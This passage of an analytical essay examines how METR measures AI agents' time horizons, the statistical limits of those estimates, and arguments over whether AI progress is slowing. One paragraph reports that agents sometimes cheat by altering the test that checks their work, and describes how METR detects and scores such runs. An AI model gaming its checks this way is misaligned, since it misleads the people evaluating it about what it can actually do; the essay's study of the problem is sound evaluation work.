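| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 2.3 |

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, although the model itself had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software it uses to run the tests. Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. On TH1, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate.

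Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, the line became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Yearly growth on TH1 | Yearly growth on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old values in both columns. The 95% intervals in the second row overlap, at 129 to 211 days for TH1 and 107 to 161 days for TH1.1. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties from the old ones, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different things.

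Both suites show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period, but the size of the speed-up depends on the suite. Growth rates from METR's chart range from under fourfold to seventeenfold a year, depending on the suite and the starting year, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret unless both are named.

### Why a strong model has no upper bound

An evaluator can say that a model's horizon is below a certain length only if the model fails tasks of about that length. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks took people exactly 16 hours and that β is known to be 1. The formula then converts the number of tasks solved into a horizon.

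| Long tasks solved | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 31 | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours |
| 16 of 31 | 17 hours | 8 to 35 hours |
| 25 of 31 | 67 hours | 27 to 160 hours |
| 29 of 31 | 230 hours | 55 to 970 hours |
| 31 of 31 | none | 130 hours upward |

When a model solves about half of the 31 tasks, the interval runs from half the estimate to double. When it solves 29, the estimate depends heavily on the two failures. It would double if the model solved one more task, or if one of the two failed tasks turned out to be faulty and impossible to solve. If a model solves all 31, its results fit a horizon of a thousand hours as well as one of a million, because no existing task could distinguish between them.

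TH1.1 mixes tasks of many lengths, so real estimates become unreliable more gradually than this. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, still shows the pattern. Lee gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is less than half the estimate, and the upper end is five and a half times as large. The interval spans nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR has described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

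Lee notes that the estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. The shared errors that Kwa and colleagues describe weaken this conclusion slightly. If the tasks were too easy for their length, both models benefited, so the comparison between them is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. But a missing upper bound affects only the model that fails too few tasks, so it still makes the comparison uncertain.

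Choices in the statistical software also affect the estimates more for the most capable models. Such software usually includes regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values of the quantities it fits. The penalty has little effect when there are plenty of successes and failures on both sides of the 50% point. When there are few or no failures, it affects how far beyond the longest task the curve crosses 50%.

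On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this part of its program that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. *The scariest chart in AI*, an undated Natural20 newsletter, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours with an upper end of 98 hours, presumably from before the correction. Lee's April article gives lower figures of 12 and 66 hours. Such a change affects the trend far less than the single estimate. Lowering the latest horizon by a fifth removes about a third of a doubling. Horizons had doubled roughly eight times since the start of 2024, so the doubling time lengthens by about 4%.

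In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's result was at the edge of that range. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement among people who took the result as a sign of take-off. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger than its predecessors on METR's tasks, but it cannot show by how much. A single point at the edge of the suite is also weak evidence about whether growth had changed pace.

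Cheating makes the last few results even harder to interpret. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks its work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to find such runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

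In the simplified suite of 31 tasks, the way METR counts cheating can more than double a model's horizon. If a model solves 20 tasks honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 5, its horizon is 67 hours when the cheated tasks count as successes, 53 hours when METR leaves them out, and 29 hours when they count as failures. Each rule has some justification, because an agent that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task. On shorter tasks, where a model has hundreds of other results, five doubtful runs would hardly affect the estimate.

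Because hard tasks are scarce, people also extrapolate time horizons instead of measuring them. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own trend. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

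Naam's factor of 33 between the charts and real work depends on the same kind of extrapolation. He puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at 16 minutes, which implies a benchmark horizon of just under nine hours. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about four hours, for Mythos Preview. The models inside OpenAI in October were newer, so a longer benchmark horizon is plausible, but no one had measured it, and an error in the rule of thumb would change the factor.

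### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The time horizon still grew exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

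That is the same as the rate TH1 gave for models since 2024 (109 days) and slower than the rate from TH1.1 (89 days). The suites differ too much for the second comparison to show a slowdown. The new result does weigh against the suspicion that rapid growth was an artefact of the older, shorter tasks. If it had been, we would expect longer tasks to show a clearly slower trend.

Progress has also been faster than METR first forecast. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, so it would need about three and a half more doublings to reach 167. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in spring 2027, more than a year before the early end of the forecast range. This assumes that the 16-hour figure was about right and that the trend continues,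 and it applies only to tasks like METR's.

The measured trend now depends heavily on the estimated task lengths. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but errors that grow with task length would distort it. Suppose tasks estimated at eight hours really take eight hours, but tasks estimated at 64 hours take only 32. A series of models whose measured time horizon rose from 8 to 64 hours, or three doublings, would really have risen from 8 to 32, or two doublings. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be 5.4 months.

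The error could as easily run the other way, since people often underestimate how long large projects will take. Growth would then be faster than measured. METR had already corrected the human time for 26 of its tasks when preparing TH1.1. Timing people would settle the matter, but this is very expensive for tasks that take several weeks.

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models judgement tasks, including designing new evaluations, and the models did worse on these than on coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests, said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and called for much more work of this kind. Longer verifiable tasks can let METR measure longer time horizons, but they can't show how far progress carries over to judgement tasks.

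### Half the time, or four times in five

The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems. He argued that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if the threshold is 80% or 95%.

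He is right about the 80% horizon, for a while. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours, and many tasks were still longer than that. At the recent pace, two more doublings would bring that horizon to 16 hours as well in less than nine months. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. If faults made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

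METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the original paper. Over six years, then, accepting Marcus's objection shortens the horizons but hardly changes how fast they grow. Over a few months, the two horizons can diverge. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better than older models at long tasks but no more reliable on half-hour ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR tested the model on TH1, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio between the two is nearly 11, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

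OpenAI's records of its own agents may show the same thing. Between March and October 2026, they show a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these four percentages into horizons if we treat every task in a group as having the same length, the geometric mean of the group's limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
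|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation is crude, because it draws a curve through two points and extends it to tasks much shorter than either. Still, the same four success rates give fast growth at the 50% threshold and almost none at the 80% threshold. The gains were proportionally larger on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited growth in the 80% time horizon. Naam uses the 80% threshold to argue that real work is falling behind the forecasts. At the 50% threshold, the agents at OpenAI were improving nearly as fast as METR's chart would predict.

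This also shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed logistic curve when success rates are far from 50%. Near 50%, a model has both successes and failures, so almost any smooth curve would give a similar answer. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good but note that success rates jump between tasks under a minute and those over a minute, which come from different collections. Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes is a more serious problem, because it affects the slope. The effect is mainly on the models of 2023 and 2024, whose horizons passed through that range, so it casts more doubt on the size of the recent speed-up than on whether horizons are still growing.

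### Whose hours the chart counts

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people. The people METR timed were not typical, as most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If METR had hired slower workers, the same tasks would have counted as longer, and every model's horizon would have risen. Leaving out failed attempts may have lowered the horizons, if the people who gave up would have taken the longest.

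The largest known distortion comes from how well people already know a project when they start. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as their record on other tasks predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the staff's times.

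An employer who measures tasks by how long they take experienced staff should therefore divide METR's horizons by about 5 to 18, which reduces a 16-hour horizon to between one and three hours. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, the same correction would explain much of Naam's factor of 33. It would leave a factor of about two to seven for everything else, including the messiness of real work and extrapolation errors.

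The correction would also change the growth rate, but only if it varied with the length of the task. Suppose contractors needed five times as long as insiders on a task that took the contractors one hour, but 18 times as long on one that took them 16 hours. A rise from 1 hour to 16 on METR's chart, which is four doublings, would then correspond to a rise from 12 minutes to 53 in insiders' time, which is only about two. Growth measured in insiders' time would be about half as fast.

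The limited evidence suggests the reverse. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software for which annotators had estimated how long someone familiar with the code would need. Horizons on it doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers suggest that estimates of insiders' time may understate contractors' time most on the easier tasks. An hour spent reading unfamiliar code adds proportionally far more to a ten-minute repair than to a two-day one. If so, using contractors' times makes progress look slower than using insiders' times would. The evidence is thin, since training on public code could also have sped up the SWE-bench trend. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and together these results make the choice of people a weak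 reason to doubt the slope.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin also complains that the tasks are contrived, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Marcus adds that they are all about software. METR accepts that agents do worse on less tidy tasks, and that horizons in other fields differ, probably by several orders of magnitude. These differences lower the level of the time horizon for most kinds of work.

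It is harder to say whether artificial tasks also exaggerate the growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. Kwa and colleagues also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, scarce resources and surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rate rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

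This is useful evidence that progress isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. It doesn't show much more than that, because even the messier half consisted of self-contained tasks with automatic scoring. A trend that held for slightly untidy tasks might not hold for work where people disagree about what a good result would be. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out meaningfully slower growth on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

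In *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, Kwa has since guessed that horizons on METR's kind of task will double every three to four months, while those on more realistic tasks will follow the older trend of doubling every seven months. Over two years, a horizon would grow about 116-fold if it doubled every three and a half months, and about 11-fold if it doubled every seven. Both would be rapid progress, but the gap between the two horizons would widen by a factor of about ten.

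## The arguments that progress is slowing or soon will

By November 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizon showed a slowdown. People who expect one argue mainly from what has driven progress so far and how long it can continue. Some of their arguments show that each gain costs more than the last, while others imply that gains will come more slowly. Rising costs alone are not evidence of a slowdown, because they slow progress only when spending stops keeping up with them.

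### Larger training runs

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next word. Its error on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 90% gives an error of 0.11, and 50% gives 0.69. The average error, L, falls as the amount of computation in training, C, grows. Researchers call the curve a scaling law:

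L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the error that no model could remove, because people don't write predictably. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls. Naam notes that pretraining follows such a power law and calculates how much extra input is needed for various exponents. The table applies the same arithmetic to halving the reducible error. The last column assumes that computation quadruples every year.

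| Exponent | Computation needed to halve the reducible error | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1 |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 5 |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10 |

At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation removes only 11% of the reducible error. These severe diminishing returns have been there from the start, because under the law every tenfold increase in computation removes the same share of the remaining reducible error. A company that quadruples its computation each year therefore reduces this error by the same percentage each year, at a steeply rising cost. Progress slows only if computation grows more slowly or the error stops following the law.

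The error is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A model that gets each step of a 100-step mathematical proof right 98% of the time completes the whole proof 13% of the time. If its success on each step rises to 99%, it completes the proof 37% of the time. The average error on those steps falls by only 0.01, but the model produces nearly three times as many correct proofs. A model can also get better at predicting text without becoming more useful, for example by memorising more trivia.

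In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting diminishing returns as they scaled up their next flagship models. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarises the reports. According to Reuters, the companies had nearly run out of text written by people and were spending more for disappointing results, and energy shortages had set back training.

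The reports were right about pretraining, as far as outsiders can tell. One of the models they covered, OpenAI's Orion, came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On the ECI it scored well above the best model of a year earlier, but five points below o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in December 2024. Larger-scale pretraining still improved models, but by then OpenAI had a better model made with a different method.

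Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI had told Tech Brew to expect this. She saw performance levelling off in pretraining but much room for improvement in post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Within weeks OpenAI demonstrated o3. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that its benchmark results were well beyond what people had anticipated, but that the eventual release disappointed people whose hopes the demonstration had raised. The best ECI score rose by 23 points between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

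The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. This increase is a less reliable sign of progress because some of the benchmark's items are faulty, so a score near 100% may partly reflect memorised answers.

Companies had reasons to move money away from pretraining. Transformer attributes the lack of very large new models partly to reasoning, which for a time offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspected in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI thought an extra dollar was better spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

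Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, made the same point more optimistically in a post that Transformer quotes. He wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but is on hold until reasoning reaches the stage where each further gain requires multiplying the computation. That was a fair answer to the reports of 2024, but it implies that progress in reasoning will also come to require much more computation.

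### A boost that can happen only once

When companies first trained reasoning models, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of their training computation, so they could increase it very quickly. Suppose it uses 1% of a company's training computation and grows twentyfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share would rise to 5% after one year, 25% after two and an impossible 125% after three. Once reinforcement learning uses all the computation available, it can grow only as fast as the total, doubling twice a year instead of more than four times. If gains depend on the number of doublings, reinforcement learning would then improve models less than half as fast.

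If this argument is right, gains will come more slowly, and the change should be fairly sudden. The LessWrong forecast of slower growth in time horizons from 2026 or 2027 is based on the same reasoning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a broader case in a series of essays. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, and that most recent gains in reasoning come from using far more computation each time a model runs.

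One reason for the poor scaling is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, a model makes 10,000 predictions on a text of 10,000 words and can compare each with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 words and learn only whether the attempt succeeded. If half its attempts succeed, that result carries one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. If only 5% succeed, it carries about 0.3 bits on average. Longer and harder tasks therefore give less information per hour of computation, and these are the tasks developers most want models to improve on.

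Counting bits probably exaggerates the problem. Most of the predictions in pretraining concern things like grammar and phrasing, which a good model already handles, whereas the single bit from a programming task shows whether the program works. Developers can also score the steps along the way. Still, the problem Ord identifies is real, and it grows with the length of the task.

The cost of running the models matters even more to Ord's argument. Suppose a reasoning model costs 1% more to train than its predecessor but uses 30 times as much computation per answer. The company pays the extra 1% once, but it pays for 30 times the computation whenever somebody uses the model at full strength, so having more customers doesn't spread that cost. Ord also suggests that the cost of getting agents to do longer tasks may be growing faster than the length of the tasks.

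If he is right about agents, their price advantage over people will shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose a person charges 60 dollars an hour, and an agent does a one-hour task for 1 dollar, with its costs rising twentyfold each time the task becomes ten times longer. The person would cost 60 times as much as the agent for a one-hour task, but 30 times as much for a ten-hour task.

| Length of task | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Person's cost divided by agent's |
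|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1 | $60 | 60 |
| 10 hours | $20 | $600 | 30 |
| 100 hours | $400 | $6,000 | 15 |

The agent in this example could do tasks a hundred times longer and still cost much less than a person. Progress can stay rapid for years while costs rise in this way, but not indefinitely.

The usual reply is that the cost of an ability falls quickly once a model has it. A developer can have an expensive model make many long attempts at a problem, keep the ones that pass a check, and train a cheaper model on them. The cheaper model then reaches the answer with less computation. For example, GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI sold far more cheaply than o1, scored 144 on the ECI in August 2025, slightly above o1's score of 142.7 eight months earlier.

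The best performance can become more expensive while last year's best becomes cheap. Ord's argument is strong on the rising price of the best performance but weak on the falling price of older performance. It bears more on who can afford the newest abilities in their first few months, and on a company's profits, than on whether the abilities keep improving.

If the boost from reinforcement learning had already run out, growth should have slowed by now. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in August 2025, thought the data fitted a single jump when o3 was released in April, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about three and a half hours. If horizons had kept doubling at the historical rate of about every 210 days, the best one in spring 2026 would have been about eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours. Even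 with the wide uncertainty in that estimate, a single jump now looks unlikely.

METR's November update, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, supports the same conclusion. The LessWrong forecast allowed for the slowdown to come in 2027, so it still has a year to come true. Outsiders don't know what share of training computation now goes to reinforcement learning, so they can't tell how close companies are to the limit.

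### Chips, power, data and money

Every route to better models needs inputs, and no input can keep multiplying forever. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts for an assessment every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 conclusions from November 2026. The first is that building AI with ever more computation and data has run into shortages of both, which is moving the frontier toward reasoning and more computation per answer.

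*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and computation for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It ends by concluding that the pace of the past five years has been unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five will be just as surprising, so the headline does not mean that the panel predicts progress will stop. The move toward reasoning had also begun two years earlier, and the ECI rose faster during those two years than before.

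The best-known limit is the data shortage. Data Stewards, discussing Stanford's annual AI Index, cites projections that high-quality text written by people could run out between 2026 and 2032. This would mainly affect pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at tasks, so the developer needs tasks and a way to score those attempts instead of more text. The shortage would then be of tasks hard enough for the model to still learn from.

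Power and land are shorter-term problems. The AI100 panel warns that data centres are straining energy and freshwater supplies, and Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Such votes can delay individual sites or push them elsewhere. How much they slow progress depends on how many other places will accept data centres and how soon those places can connect them to a power supply.

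Money sets the most predictable limit. A company that spends 10 billion dollars a year on computation and triples that amount every year would need 2.4 trillion dollars a year after five years, roughly Italy's annual economic output. Cheaper chips would ease this limit but not remove it. Investors may lose patience sooner, since the AI100 panel finds that AI "is not yet paying its way" in either companies' returns or national statistics. Greenblatt expected the growth of computation to start slowing around 2029.

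If inputs grew more slowly, progress would slow but not stop. Suppose the ECI rises 14 points a year, with 8 coming from quadrupling computation and 6 from better methods. If computation only doubled each year, its contribution would fall to 4 points and the total to 10. Progress would slow by about a third but still be faster than it was before 2024. The actual slowdown would depend on how much progress comes from computation and whether researchers could find better methods without the extra computation for experiments.

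Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who conclude that faster growth in inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. Suppose each doubling of a company's inputs adds 7 ECI points, and its inputs go from doubling once a year to doubling twice a year. Its score would then rise by 14 points a year instead of 7, even though research had become no more productive. If inputs went back to doubling once a year, the gain would return to 7 points a year.

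The LessWrong forecast assumes the opposite, that developers achieved the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 without computing costs growing any faster than before. If so, the recent speed comes mostly from better methods and depends less on spending. Both accounts could be partly right if companies moved a steadily growing budget into a more productive kind of training. "Inputs" can also mean researchers, data, experiments or computation for running models, and a study can reach a different answer depending on which of these it counts. METR's assessment of Anthropic ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause there, but it covers only one company and one input.

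The finding is easier to apply to the future than to the past. Even if better methods caused most of the acceleration, developers now spend so much that the next few doublings of spending will clearly be difficult. Anyone who forecasts that the present pace will last into the 2030s has to explain where the money will come from, or what will replace it.

### Can AI supply its own researchers?

If models can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of those models, which then find further improvements. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but argues that returns diminish at each step. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

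Suppose, as a simple model, that each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then comes sooner than the last only if twice as many researchers do research more than 1.5 times as fast.

| What doubling the researchers does | Research output multiplied by | Time to the next doubling, compared with the last |
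|---|---|---|
| Speeds up research more than in proportion | 2.6 | 0.58 times |
| Speeds it up in proportion | 2 | 0.75 times |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.06 times |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.40 times |
| Logarithmic, going from 1 to 2 million researchers | 1.05 | 1.43 times |

The first two rows lead to an explosion, at least until something else becomes scarce. In the last three, each doubling takes longer than the last. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume the figure of 2.6 in a 2026 paper, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume in an illustrative model that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam finds that in the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents, the returns on harder problems were logarithmic or worse.

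Naam accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems sooner, but doubts that they can solve harder ones. OpenAI said in 2026 that around 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. Naam points out that the number of agents measures how much labour went in, not what the extra agents contributed. 1,000 agents might have been enough, or 5,000 might have failed.

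The exception may be larger than Naam allows. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments, such as trying 200 variations of a training method to see which works best. A laboratory with twice as many agents could run twice as many experiments, so the returns would be close to proportional until it ran out of computing power. Naam's evidence bears more directly on conceptual breakthroughs that require one very good idea rather than many mediocre ones. He admits that the data on this are thin.

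His argument is also about an explosion, which is a much stronger claim than continued progress. Suppose feedback one-tenth to one-fifth as strong as an explosion requires means that each improvement leads to another that is one-tenth to one-fifth as large, and so on. Together, these further improvements would add between 11% and 25% to the original. That would be a modest addition to progress from other causes and would not slow it. Naam expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

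He does draw one conclusion that points toward a slowdown, based on Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. If the report is right, AI's help may be compensating for research that is becoming harder, and the pace would drop without it. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI's help more than compensated at that company.

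### The limits of the present kind of model

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI laboratory for many years, argues that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence, however much money companies spend on them. In one version of the argument, a model writes one word at a time, and each word carries a small risk, e, of a mistake that makes the answer wrong. The chance that an answer of n words stays correct is then (1 − e)^n. With a risk of 0.1% per word, an answer of 1,000 words is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words is almost never right.

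The formula assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Early models often couldn't, but METR reviewed failed runs and found that o1 seldom got stuck repeating a failed action. Agents now complete tasks that involve far more than 10,000 words of reasoning and commands, which would be close to impossible if they could not recover from mistakes. This version of the argument has not held up. LeCun's wider objection, that a system trained mostly on text lacks an adequate understanding of the physical world, remains unresolved, and tests of programming or mathematics provide little evidence about it.

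Gary Marcus puts more weight on reliability, and the evidence supports him better there. A rough calculation from OpenAI's records suggests that its agents improved quickly by the 50% standard in 2026 but hardly at all by the 80% standard. A model that produces brilliant results half the time may still be a poor substitute for an employee. But this is an argument about usefulness, and the same models have kept getting better at longer tasks.

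In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) identified a more specific gap: language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. He argued that this is the main reason it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them, and that large companies were holding back from AI because of this difficulty, not out of stubbornness. A new employee who gets a report wrong can learn from the criticism and do better on the next one. A model can keep notes on the criticism, but it does not build up skill in the same way.

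METR's trend doesn't test the argument that a lack of continual learning holds models back, because METR's tasks are self-contained and don't require a month's experience with a client. A model could do very well on them and still be no better in its second month at a company than in its first. The lack of continual learning also gives no reason to expect progress on METR's tasks to slow.

All three critics describe a ceiling rather than a change of pace. Suppose time horizons follow an S-shaped curve toward some maximum, with a doubling time of four months at the start. When models reach 10% of the maximum, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, too little to notice in measurements as noisy as METR's. About a year later they reach 50%, and growth is half as fast as at the start. We therefore can't rule out a ceiling a few doublings away from the trend so far, and people might recognise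 one only when progress was already slowing sharply.

A disappointing release does not necessarily mean that AI progress has reached a ceiling. Gains from pretraining seemed to be levelling off in 2024, but progress continued through reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. Overall progress can stay steady even if each method has a limit, as long as researchers keep finding new methods. Nobody has shown that a successor to reinforcement learning exists, or that developers need one yet.

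### The record of earlier predictions

Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a year before GPT-4 came out. Predictions like that are hard to score because they aren't tied to a particular measurement or date. The predictions below are more specific.

| Made | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Press reports: diminishing returns to larger pretraining runs | Apparently right about pretraining, but overall progress continued |
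| Early 2025 | Redwood Research: a 50% horizon of 8 hours plausible by August 2025 | About six months late |
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues: a horizon of one working month between 2028 and 2031 | On course for spring 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met, though the period has not ended |
| August 2025 | Redwood Research: horizons double about every 170 days for two years | About 110 days so far |
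| Early 2026 | LessWrong: a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | No sign of it yet |

Greenblatt's August 2025 review is the most instructive because he checked his own expectations and published the numbers. At the start of 2025, he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, especially on automatically scored programming tasks. He thought much more reinforcement learning might raise models' 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours on METR's task suite at the time.

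He sensibly lowered his odds that AI could fully automate AI research. His estimate fell from 25% to 15% for the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% for the start of 2033. He expected steady progress, with horizons doubling about every 170 days and reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

Fast progress then followed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the eight-hour mark came roughly half a year after the date he had considered. He was wrong twice, in opposite directions, and by less than the disagreement between optimists and sceptics might suggest. A few months of data moved him from one error to the other, which is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a single release.

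He also gave a 25% chance that models would complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The chance now looks closer to 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours, which would have to double 5.4 times to reach one working month. At METR's latest doubling rate, that would take about 19 months from spring 2026, to around the end of 2027. It would take longer if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the headline trend, as OpenAI's records suggest it might.

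Anthropic made the most ambitious prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the White House. Anthropic expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering, by late 2026 or early 2027. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that AI may be approaching that level in mathematics. The prediction looks likely to fail in most other disciplines, since the two leading models of November 2026 fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an ordinary employee.

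The numerical forecasts support people who expected fast progress more than those who expected a plateau, though the dates in the boldest forecasts were too early. These six predictions are a small, hand-picked sample. Naam notes that forecasters in general have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so. Greenblatt came closest in a footnote, where he warned that METR's tasks might stop giving useful measurements beyond about eight hours. Nine months later, METR put the limit at 16 hours.

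## What it takes to make a hard task

To measure beyond METR's 16-hour limit, evaluators need tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks. Programmers do plenty of work that long, but very little of it makes a usable test. The best models must fail the task, a qualified stranger must be able to complete it from written instructions, and graders must be able to score the result the same way every time.

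In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of METR's longer tasks. The agent must write software that processes payments in several currencies as they arrive from different time zones, without counting any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Marcus thinks poorly of the chart METR built from tasks like this, but he praises how carefully experts proposed, vetted and edited the tasks over several rounds.

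### From an idea to a working environment

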